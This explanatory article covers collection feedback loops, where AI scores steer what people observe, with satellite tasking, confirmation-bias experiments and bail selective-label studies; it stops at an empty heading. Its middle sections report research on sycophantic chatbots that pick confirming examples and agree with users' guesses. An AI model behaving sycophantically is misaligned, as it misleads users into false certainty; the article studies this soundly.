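# When people guided by AI also decide what data to collect next

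## How the loop works

A collection loop is a cycle in which a predictive model's output influences where people look for new data, and the data they gather then influence the model or the people who use it. Such a loop can arise wherever someone who reads a model's output also decides how to use limited resources for observation. A doctor reads a risk score and orders a scan for one patient but not another. A police commander reads a crime forecast and sends a patrol to one street. Intelligence services use the word "tasking" for telling satellites, agents or other collectors what to gather. Each choice about whom, what or where to observe, test, search or measure next is a collection decision.

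The loop can produce self-confirming data, which appear to support a belief because people used that belief to choose where to look. The data can be accurate, with every scan showing a real tumour and every photograph a real truck. But people can go wrong when they assume how these cases compare with the patients nobody scanned and the sites nobody photographed.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose an intelligence service watches several industrial sites by satellite and uses a model to score each site for suspicious activity. The model gives site A a high score, which leads an analyst to believe that A is active. The analyst then asks for more photographs of A, and since satellite time is scarce, other sites get fewer. The photographs provide a count of sightings at A that month. That count goes back to the analyst and into the dataset from which engineers will build the next version of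 the model.

The route through the dataset depends on retraining, or fitting a model again on data gathered since its last deployment. If the engineers train the new version on the number of sightings at each site, site A will look like a place with many sightings, and its score will stay high or rise. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an account of maintenance problems at Google, calls this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. It warns that such loops are harder to detect when engineers update a model infrequently, because the effect builds up gradually.

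The half of the loop that runs through the analyst doesn't require retraining the model. The analyst already believed that A was active, and after seeing more sightings becomes more confident and orders still more photographs. This would continue even if engineers deleted the model after its first output.

Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, described the whole cycle for intelligence work. A system that selects and summarises reports shapes what an analyst believes, those beliefs prompt new collection, and the new collection changes the pool of reports the system selects from. Stray called this a "secondary feedback loop", slower than the loop between an analyst's clicks and the system's rankings but perhaps more consequential. Stray supported this account with argument and research on commercial recommender systems, but did not measure such a loop in a working intelligence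 service.

Both routes do more damage when the person and the model each treat the other as an independent source. If the model's score rises because of photographs the analyst ordered, and the analyst then cites the higher score as a second reason to suspect A, the analyst has counted the same photographs twice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out how far such double counting can go. In their formal model, one AI adviser and N − 1 human users all estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each user takes a fresh, noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, treating that estimate as independent evidence even though the AI built it from the users' own earlier beliefs.

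Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means full trust. Each round trip between the users and the AI multiplies recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users. If this factor is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows faster than fresh measurements can add to it, so the noise in the earliest measurements never averages out and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users and one AI, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1.

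That result is a theorem about idealised agents, and the empirical support for it is weaker. In logs of real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after the release of some new versions, though in some cases diversity rose over time. Their work also covers only beliefs, not the choice of what to measure. The users in the formal model take unbiased measurements at a steady rate forever, and they can still go wrong together. When people also choose what data to collect, the measurements depend on what they already believe.

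### Counts, rates and search effort

In the site A example, suspicious activity shows up in 20% of photographs every month. In January the satellite takes 10 photographs and the analyst finds 2 sightings. In February, after the model's high score, the satellite takes 25 photographs and the analyst finds 5. A monthly report that lists sightings will make activity appear to have more than doubled, even though nothing at the site has changed.

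The number of sightings is a count. The share of photographs that contain one is a rate. Search effort is how much looking people did in a place or group, as distinct from how much they found, and here it is the number of photographs. On average,

count = rate × search effort

so a count can rise because the rate rose or because people looked harder. Dividing by effort separates the two: 2 out of 10 and 5 out of 25 are both 20%. The extra photographs do have some value. They cut the standard error of the estimated rate (a measure of how far chance is likely to throw it off) from about 13 percentage points to 8. The analyst may therefore be more confident that the rate is near 20%, and has no reason to think that it went up.

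People often compare counts anyway. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) describes an experiment by the psychologists Denes-Raj and Epstein in which a majority preferred an 8-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance. In the usual version, participants win by drawing a red bean from a bowl. Some pick the bowl with more red beans even though they know the other bowl gives better odds, according to *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* (2019). Warnings may not help much. In the group judgment experiments in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (2018), participants gave extra weight to arguments they had encountered more often, in some cases even after a warning about repetition. A trained analyst with a spreadsheet might do better than participants in these laboratory tasks. Still, according to *Case Study: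 Iraq* (2005), by a US presidential commission, satellite analysts in 2002 may have mistaken a surge in photographs of Iraq for a surge in Iraqi activity.

The error can last indefinitely once counts also determine the next round of effort. For example, if site B has the same 20% rate as A but got 10 photographs in the month when A got 25, A has 5 sightings and B has 2. A model then learns each site's share of all sightings, and a planner divides next month's 35 photographs in those proportions. A gets five-sevenths of them, or 25, and B gets 10. On average, the next month again yields 5 and 2 sightings, and retraining returns the same model.

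This is a stable point, meaning that retraining leaves the model unchanged because it fits the data its own use produces. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) formally defined the idea and showed that a stable model need not be the best one. The model here attributes five-sevenths of the activity to A, when the true share is half, and retraining on fresh counts will not tend to correct it. Worse, the planner might assign all 35 photographs to A. The expected count is then 7 against 0, and B's rate is 0 out of 0, which is undefined, though a table of sightings will show it as zero.

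### Predictions that change events, and recommenders that change reading

The satellite changes only the record of site A, not the site itself. Other predictions change the event they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of a prediction that fulfils itself, in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The review also describes a prediction that defeats itself. A model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange extra follow-up care and the patient stays well.

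Prediction is called performative when deploying a model changes the data it is later applied to. Taken literally, the term also covers collection loops, since moving the cameras changes the data. (The lending case below covers the formal theory.) How to repair the damage depends on whether the prediction changed only the record or the event itself. If only the record changed, someone can photograph site B and find out what is there. If the event changed, more observation won't show whether the patient would have lived with treatment, so researchers need comparable cases in which nobody acted on the prediction. Some predictions change both the record and the event. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a crime forecast influences where police go, and their presence may deter crime.

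A recommender system, which selects items for a person from a larger set, can influence what the person believes without affecting what data is collected. Stray therefore distinguishes bias in what analysts read from bias in what their service collects. If a recommender shows an analyst only reports on site A, a colleague can still search the archive for reports on site B. But if the analyst then directs a satellite away from site B, there will be no new reports on it to find.

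### Where the loop fits in a published classification

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts their feedback loops by which part of the process a decision changes.

| Type of loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
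| Individual | A person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | A person's measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A policing model receives crime records only from patrolled neighbourhoods |
| Outcome | The event the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

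The retraining half of a collection loop belongs to the ML model type. According to Pagan and colleagues, there is no such loop if new cases enter the dataset regardless of the decision, however often engineers retrain the model. At the other extreme, a case enters only when the decision goes one way. This produces selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision allowed people to observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) analyzes this problem formally, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Sites A and B are a milder example because site B still gets some photographs.

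None of the five types covers the half of the loop that runs through the analyst's own belief. Each type traces an effect of the decision on the people being assessed, their measurements or the training data, while a human decision-maker's other knowledge enters the scheme only as outside information. Under this classification, it would not count as a loop if an analyst grew more certain with every batch of photographs while nobody retrained the model. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that others could extend the classification, and they stress that several types can operate together.

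### When following the model is sensible, and when it misleads

It is often right to look where a model's scores are highest. Suppose that ten of 100 sites show suspicious activity in 20% of photographs, the other ninety show it in 2%, and the model correctly identifies the ten. Fifty photographs of those ten sites will yield about 10 sightings, compared with about 2 if the fifty are spread evenly over all the sites. Hospitals give scarce tests to the patients at highest risk for the same reason.

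New photographs can also correct the model. If it gives a high score to a quiet site, the photographs come back empty and the score should fall. But high scores determine where people point the cameras, so people check the model's overestimates and not its underestimates. The errors that remain will tend to be at active sites where nobody looks. Even an overestimate gets corrected only if what people observe can count against the belief behind it. If the suspicious activity at A is really a water truck on its rounds, A will keep producing sightings at a rate of 20% for as long as anyone photographs it.

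Unequal search effort does fairly little harm by itself. If 25 photographs of A give a count of 5 and 10 photographs of B give a count of 2, a log of the number of photographs shows that the rates are the same. Without the log, the analyst or the training set receives only the counts, and nobody can calculate the rates. Places that nobody searched are a harder problem, because even a perfect log shows only that there is no rate to calculate. The model can guess from similar sites, but no observation will test the guess.

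Dividing by effort also assumes that every photograph is equally likely to show a truck. If the analyst photographs A at the hours when trucks usually arrive, both the count and the rate at A will rise, again with no change at the site. A useful log therefore has to include when and why someone looked, as well as how often.

The direct remedy for missing data is exploration, which means collecting data where the model does not recommend it, to learn what is there. Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to a system's choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. A simulation by Pagan and colleagues shows that even a little accidental exploration can help. They gave a recommender a thousand simulated users in two groups, one more interested in a certain item than the other. The system recommended the item only to users whose predicted interest exceeded one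 half, and it recorded responses only from users who received the recommendation. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other group much longer. They eventually recovered because measurement noise occasionally pushed the predicted interest of someone in the less interested group above the threshold, which gave the system a response to learn from. A service that photographs only its ten top-scoring sites, with scores that barely change from month to month, would rarely explore by accident in this way.

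## Experiments on people who ask an AI before choosing what to check

In the site A example, the analyst's half of the loop works only if the model's score changes which photographs the analyst orders. Experiments more often measure whether AI output changes what people conclude, but a person can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Fewer experiments record what people ask for, open or test after seeing AI output, and their results are less dramatic.

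### Why a guess that is too narrow survives testing

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes the classic experiment on how people test their guesses. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down their own triples, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. They could try as many as they liked before announcing an answer. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

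Suppose a student guesses that the numbers must go up by two.

| Triple tested | Fits the guess? | Fits the rule? | Effect on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 101-103-105 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | Survives, because the guess also excludes this triple |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | Refuted |

Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student who tests only triples that fit the guess will hear "yes" every time and never discover the mistake. Only a triple that fits the rule but not the guess can expose it.

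Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight triples on average, with nearly two that broke their stated ideas for every one that fitted. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four on average, and most of those fitted what they already thought. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

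Testing cases that fit a guess is often sensible, though. If the true rule had been "up by two" and the guess "increasing order", then 1-2-3 would have fitted the guess and immediately shown it to be wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by the psychologists Klayman and Ha showing that this strategy is close to the most informative one when the thing people are looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every case that fits the guess then also fits the true rule. For example, an intelligence service might believe that suspicious activity occurs only at sites with rail links, when it occurs at sites of every kind. If the service photographed only sites with rail links, it would keep finding activity and never learn about the activity elsewhere.

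### When the AI picks the examples

Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's task to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what a user seems to believe. They recruited 557 people online to work with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the AI supplied the next two. In this version, the rule was "all three numbers are even". The researchers varied the AI's instructions between groups.

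| Instructions to the AI | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show even-number triples from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show triples that break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show triples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

So the chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm the participant's guess. In a fifth group, the AI praised participants but had no instructions about triples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than a flattering tone.

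The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they stopped being sure of a wrong one. The difference in discovery between the groups with confirming and disconfirming triples could easily be due to chance. Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming triples.

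Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically why even a perfectly rational user could be misled. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first triple and p(h | d₀) the user's belief in each rule after seeing it. The user draws a guess h\* from those beliefs and tells the chatbot, which then generates an example d₁ that would be typical if h\* were true. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, as if d₁ had come from the world. Averaged over all the guesses and examples that could arise,

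E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

so belief in the true rule does not move on average. But each user keeps receiving examples built from their own guess and becomes surer of it. If users start out giving the true rule a 20% chance, after many rounds about one in five will be nearly certain of the truth and the rest nearly certain of something false. The users' only mistake is to treat the examples as independent evidence, much as in the model by Qiu and colleagues.

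In this experiment the AI chose every triple, so the results don't show that participants would have asked for narrower evidence themselves. The closest real equivalent would be an automated tasking tool that reads an analyst's hypothesis and orders photographs to match. Such a tool might also be bad at testing its own guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in language models, describes an earlier study in which models could test up to 30 triples before guessing a hidden rule. The best model succeeded 26% of the time, though newer models may well do better.

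### The questions people type

People's beliefs modestly influence what they search for. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and wrote a search term for each. A rater who did not know the hypothesis scored which way each term leaned. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their search terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 across topics. It was 0.34 in another study, where people picked a food or drink they were unsure about. Belief therefore accounts for 2% to 12% of the variation in how searches lean. Only 8% of participants in the food study said they had been trying to confirm what they believed.

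The slant of a search term then affects what people believe. When Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to google either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", or similar pairs on the other topics, the two groups' beliefs ended up 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations apart. ChatGPT's answers to opposite questions about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy produced gaps of about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. In a small study of 130 people, a second search didn't weaken the link between initial and final beliefs.

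*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that an AI changes what people ask for. The researchers asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot built on GPT-4, and both drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against their existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with a chatbot that cited its sources. Since people made about three and a half queries each, 15 points is about half a query per person.

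Participants' attitudes and essays did not differ between the systems, but chatbot users afterwards more strongly preferred an article that agreed with them over one that didn't. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made queries more one-sided, and one that challenged it did little to broaden them. The second experiment matters more for collection loops because it varied the chatbot's opinion. In the first, some of the difference between the systems may arise because people tend to write longer, more opinionated sentences in conversation than in a search box.

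### Stopping the search early

An AI can also narrow what people collect by making them feel that they have looked enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition, which describes automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers both following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

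In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs with or without computer alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, while wrong or missing alerts raised them by roughly a quarter to a third. Error counts can't show whether the students stopped checking, but the paper cites earlier research in which people who made less use of drug references followed wrong advice more often. It also cites cases where people opened the right reference and still made the error, so checking more is not always enough.

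*Check the box!* measured how much people checked information in a simulated hiring task with AI support. Participants warned about system errors clicked about 22 times in a detailed view of the information, compared with 12 in a control group. But they spent only about half as long as the control group on the level above it. Each group also had only around 30 people, and individuals varied widely, so this is weak evidence that warnings increase checking overall.

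People often look for more information because they realise they don't know something, and AI advice seems to make them less likely to admit that. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice reduced how often participants suspended judgement by about 16 percentage points. It also lowered their accuracy by about 18 points and raised their confidence. The participants did not go on to collect any information, so the link between less doubt and less searching is still an inference.

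People may also stop exploring when the information they receive is true. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, ran a game without AI in which groups of five players chose among five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60% chance of being a topaz, a 20% chance of being a ruby and a 20% chance of being a diamond, with values such as 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Players chose twice, and everyone saw the first round's finds before choosing again. Players who chose the same mountain each received the gem's full value. In some games, the researchers revealed one mountain's gem at the start.

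Suppose that gem is a ruby. An unexplored mountain is worth 4 on average:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

A player who chooses the ruby twice earns 12. A player who explores alone earns an average of 4 in the first round and 7 in the second, when they have a diamond one time in five and otherwise go back to the ruby. That totals 11, so each player does best by staying with the ruby. But when nobody knows where any gem is, five players who explore five different mountains find a diamond 67% of the time and earn about 13 each.

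The 180 participants behaved much as this predicts. Revealing a middling gem cut the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points and their chance of finding a diamond by 56%. Revealing a diamond raised earnings, and revealing a topaz made no clear difference. An AI that correctly points to a fairly good site could plausibly have the same effect as revealing a middling gem, though Hoelzemann and colleagues didn't test that.

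### Biases that grow without any change in search

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reported experiments with 1,401 participants on what people conclude when they have no say over the evidence. In the first, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on those answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged each set before seeing the model's answer to it. Those judgements were "more sad" 56% of the time overall and 61% by the final block. The bias did not grow when people saw other people's answers instead.

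The model enlarged the bias because its training answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3 points. Trained on random labels with the same tilt, it called every set sad, since the tilt was the only pattern to learn. Retraining on a noisy record could enlarge a small error in the same way. However, the experiment did not test a full loop, because nobody retrained the model on the new participants' answers, and the researchers chose which faces everyone saw.

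### Evidence that AI and search tools can help

Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two chatbots about age and mental ability. One chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives. People who used the broader chatbot ended up with a more positive view of ageing and rated the answers just as useful and relevant. Changing the tool worked better than urging people to correct for their own searches. When the researchers asked people before a search to imagine the results of the opposite search term, the gap between the two sides roughly halved. These studies measured changes in belief and did not test whether people became more accurate or searched more widely next time.

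In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, online search reduced belief in a piece of misinformation even when researchers told participants to look for support for their view. The reduction was largest among participants who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it. A search engine can return pages that contradict the query, whereas the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's confirming group could not return contradictory evidence.

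Narrowing can help when the AI is good at the task. In the game studied in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people whose options an AI had narrowed earned about 30% more than people playing alone and 2% more than the AI alone. Glickman and Sharot likewise found that working with an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

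Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, working for minutes on questions outside their expertise. Professional training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Like most of this research, the study measured how doctors read an image, not which tests they ordered.

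The stakes were usually small too. Batista and Griffiths paid $1.10 for a task that took about five minutes. Higher stakes might make people check more. But in the experiment on saying "I don't know", adding stakes reduced the rise in confidence without detectably changing the effects on suspending judgement or on accuracy.

Colleagues could help by exploring other options, or each could wait for someone else to explore. In the mountain game, the loss of exploration shrank when players competed for each gem and disappeared when competition was most intense. A similar loss seems to occur among professionals over decades. In records of genetic research from 1980 to 2019, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that diseases with a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than diseases with weak early results.

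The number of rounds could matter most. Batista and Griffiths ran three rounds, and the bias in the face experiment was still growing over 300 trials. More rounds can also help people correct their mistakes. In Wason's experiment, 21 students eventually found the rule, but Wason knew it and told them when they were wrong. Outside the laboratory, often nobody knows the answer for the cases people didn't check.

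## Bail decisions: outcomes known only for the people released

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court hearing or, in most states, commit another crime. The court can check that prediction only for people it releases, so anyone who later trains a risk model on court records has no outcomes for the people who were jailed.

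Two 2017 papers by the same five researchers made bail the best-known example of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a partial workaround, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to bail decisions in New York City.

### How the released can mislead a model

Let X stand for the facts in a defendant's file, such as age, charge and earlier missed hearings. Let Y be 1 if the defendant would miss a hearing after release, and 0 otherwise. Let O be 1 if the court observes Y because the defendant went free. A judge needs to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a person with file X would miss a hearing. A model trained on court records estimates P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1), which is the chance among people with that file whom judges released. The two are related as follows:

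P(Y = 1 | X) = P(O = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1) + P(O = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, O = 0)

Court records supply every term on the right side of the equation except the last, the rate at which detained people would have missed hearings. Judges see how defendants behave in court and what they are wearing, as well as the file, so released and detained people with the same file may carry different risks. If judges used only the file, the risks would be the same and the model's estimate would be correct.

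A judge might see 100 defendants with identical files. Sixty are calm in court and 40 are agitated. If released, 10% of the calm defendants and 40% of the agitated ones would miss a hearing. The files don't mention demeanor, but the judge notices it and releases most of the calm defendants and few of the agitated ones.

| Defendants | Number | Would miss a hearing | Released | Missed hearings on record |
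|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 | 6 | 50 | 5 |
| Agitated | 40 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 22 | 60 | 9 |

Of the 60 people released, 9 missed a hearing, or 15%. The true rate for all 100 people with this file is 22%, because 32.5% of the 40 in jail would miss a hearing if released. A model that predicts 15% will look accurate when engineers test it on other released defendants, because the same kind of judge chose to release them. A larger dataset won't help either. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) explains that a model's measured error on labelled cases need not approach its true error, however many cases there are. Without further assumptions, the data show only that between 9 and 49 of the 100 would miss a hearing, since anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained people might.

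The bias is in this direction because calmness predicts attendance in the example. If demeanour were unrelated to attendance, the 60 released people would be a fair sample of the 100 and the recorded rate would be about right. Much of the disagreement over bail algorithms is about whether the things that judges notice, but that are not in the files, are informative.

In some kinds of cases, no defendants are released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model can still produce a score for them, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes. Poverty can also keep people out of the outcome records, because judges often set money bail and defendants who can't pay it stay in jail.

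### Contraction: letting the model only detain

Judges differ in how many people they release, and a method called contraction uses those differences to compare a model with judges. Court records show whether a released person missed a hearing, so if the model would have detained that person, a researcher can count what the detention would have prevented. The records don't show whether a detained person would have missed a hearing if released. Contraction therefore starts with a lenient judge's decisions and lets the model detain more people, but not release anyone the judge detained.

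Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss a hearing.

1. A model trained on other cases ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk.
2. The researcher removes the ten with the highest scores, as if the court had detained them. That leaves 80 released, the same number as for the strict judge.
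3. The researcher counts the missed hearings among those 80. If six of the ten removed had missed a hearing, 12 remain.
4. The comparison is 12 missed hearings for the model against 15 for the strict judge, with equal numbers in jail.

Comparing the two judges doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done, but the judges must have similar defendants, so researchers look for courts that assign cases almost at random. The judges must also differ noticeably in leniency, and detention must prevent the missed hearing, as jail normally does.

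Contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also assumes that everyone that judge detained, ten people in this example, would stay detained under the policy. If the judge is unusually good at spotting high-risk defendants from information that isn't in the file, some of the model's apparent performance is due to the judge's decisions.

Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and analyse judge assignment as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether the outcome is observed but has no other connection with it. They asked when differences between judges reveal the true risk, P(Y = 1 | X), for everyone. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in missed hearings by the difference in releases. For the two caseloads above, that gives

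(18 − 15) / (90 − 80) = 30%

This can't be right, because if 30 of the 100 defendants would miss a hearing and 18 of them are among the lenient judge's 90 releases, the other 12 must be among only ten detained people. The formula fails here because it assumes that moving a case from a strict judge to a lenient one raises the chance of release equally for low-risk and high-risk people with the same file. A strict judge whose extra detentions fall mainly on high-risk people will break that assumption. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong and derive upper and lower bounds for when those conditions fail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise offers only partial answers when judges see facts that aren't in the data, unless researchers add assumptions about the missing outcomes.

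### What the New York study found

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a hearing. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants using gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The model predicted the risk of a missed hearing because that is the only risk New York asks judges to consider. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for a missed hearing in its New York results, so its headline claims about crime are easy to misread.

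Judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5% of defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released then missed a hearing. Judges might have known that these people were risky and released them anyway because they thought jail too harsh. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom stricter and more lenient judges detained, using judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency.

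The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had lowered the maximum risk they would accept, and had ranked people as the model did, their extra detentions would all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The extra detentions reduced missed hearings by 9.9%. If the model had chosen the same number of people to detain from those the lenient judges released, missed hearings would have fallen by 20.1%. The model could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction while raising the detention rate by only 2.8 percentage points.

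Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the lenient judges' skill could explain this. They trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict missed hearings among people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been screening out people who were riskier than the data showed, the predictions would have been too low, but on average they were about right. This is good evidence against that explanation, but only for people whom some judge released. The most lenient judges still detained 17.1% of defendants, and the test can't show what those people would have done.

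The study's best-known figures depend on those missing outcomes. In a second simulation, the model ranked everyone and released people whom judges had jailed. With the same number of people in jail, missed hearings fell by 24.7%. With the same number of missed hearings, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4% to 15.4%, a reduction of 42%. For these figures, Kleinberg and colleagues gave each newly released person the outcome rate of released people with similar files. This assumes there is no gap like the one between 15% and 22% in the earlier example.

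They acknowledged the danger with an example. Suppose judges never release young people with gang tattoos, which predict trouble but don't appear in the data. The simulation would then give them the same risk as young people without tattoos. As a check, the researchers made the very pessimistic assumption that everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed a hearing. The gains shrank but did not disappear, with about 14% fewer missed hearings or 19% fewer people in jail.

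Another test suggested that information outside the file made judges' decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the file, then used its predictions to choose whom to release, starting with the people judges were most likely to release. The model did much better than the judges. If demeanour and other unrecorded details had been helping the judges, the model should have done worse without them.

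All these gains assume that judges would follow the model completely. Kleinberg and colleagues presented them as a measure of what might be possible and did not test the model in a courtroom.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Economists have since tried to correct the model. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) starts with an imaginary judge who releases every defendant. If defendants were randomly assigned to judges, researchers could measure the true average risk from that judge's records. No such judge exists, but some in New York release 85% or more of defendants, and researchers can use the trend among real judges to get a rough idea of the average risk under full release.

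Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct in 26% of those released, judges who release 80% see 28%, and judges who release 90% see 30%. A straight line through these points reaches 32% at full release, which is the estimate for all defendants. Arnold and colleagues used a more flexible curve. They also estimated the relationship between misconduct and each fact in the file in the same way. These estimates are enough to fit a linear model, which adds up weighted facts to produce a score. However, the method has to extrapolate to people whom even lenient judges jail. If those people are much riskier than the trend implies, the estimate will be too low. Arnold and colleagues got similar results with several ways of extrapolating, but they had no outcomes for those people to check the results against.

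They applied the method to New York cases from the same years, counting either a missed hearing or a new arrest as misconduct. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the model's average squared error by about 12.5%. They had to estimate that improvement with the same extrapolation, because nobody has the true outcomes for everyone.

The correction hardly changed the model's racial disparity. An uncorrected model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the same economists found discrimination against Black defendants in both a machine-learning model and a simpler regression, even though neither had race in its training data.

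The disparity comes from the other facts in the file. For instance, Black defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Biased policing and prosecution could produce such a difference, so a bail model may reproduce the effects of earlier decisions about whom to stop and charge. Arnold and colleagues measured how much each fact differed by race among people with equal potential for misconduct, and subtracted that difference before training. This removed the disparity by their measure and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. The adjustment uses race explicitly, and they note that its legality is unclear.

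### Treating agreement between experts as an answer

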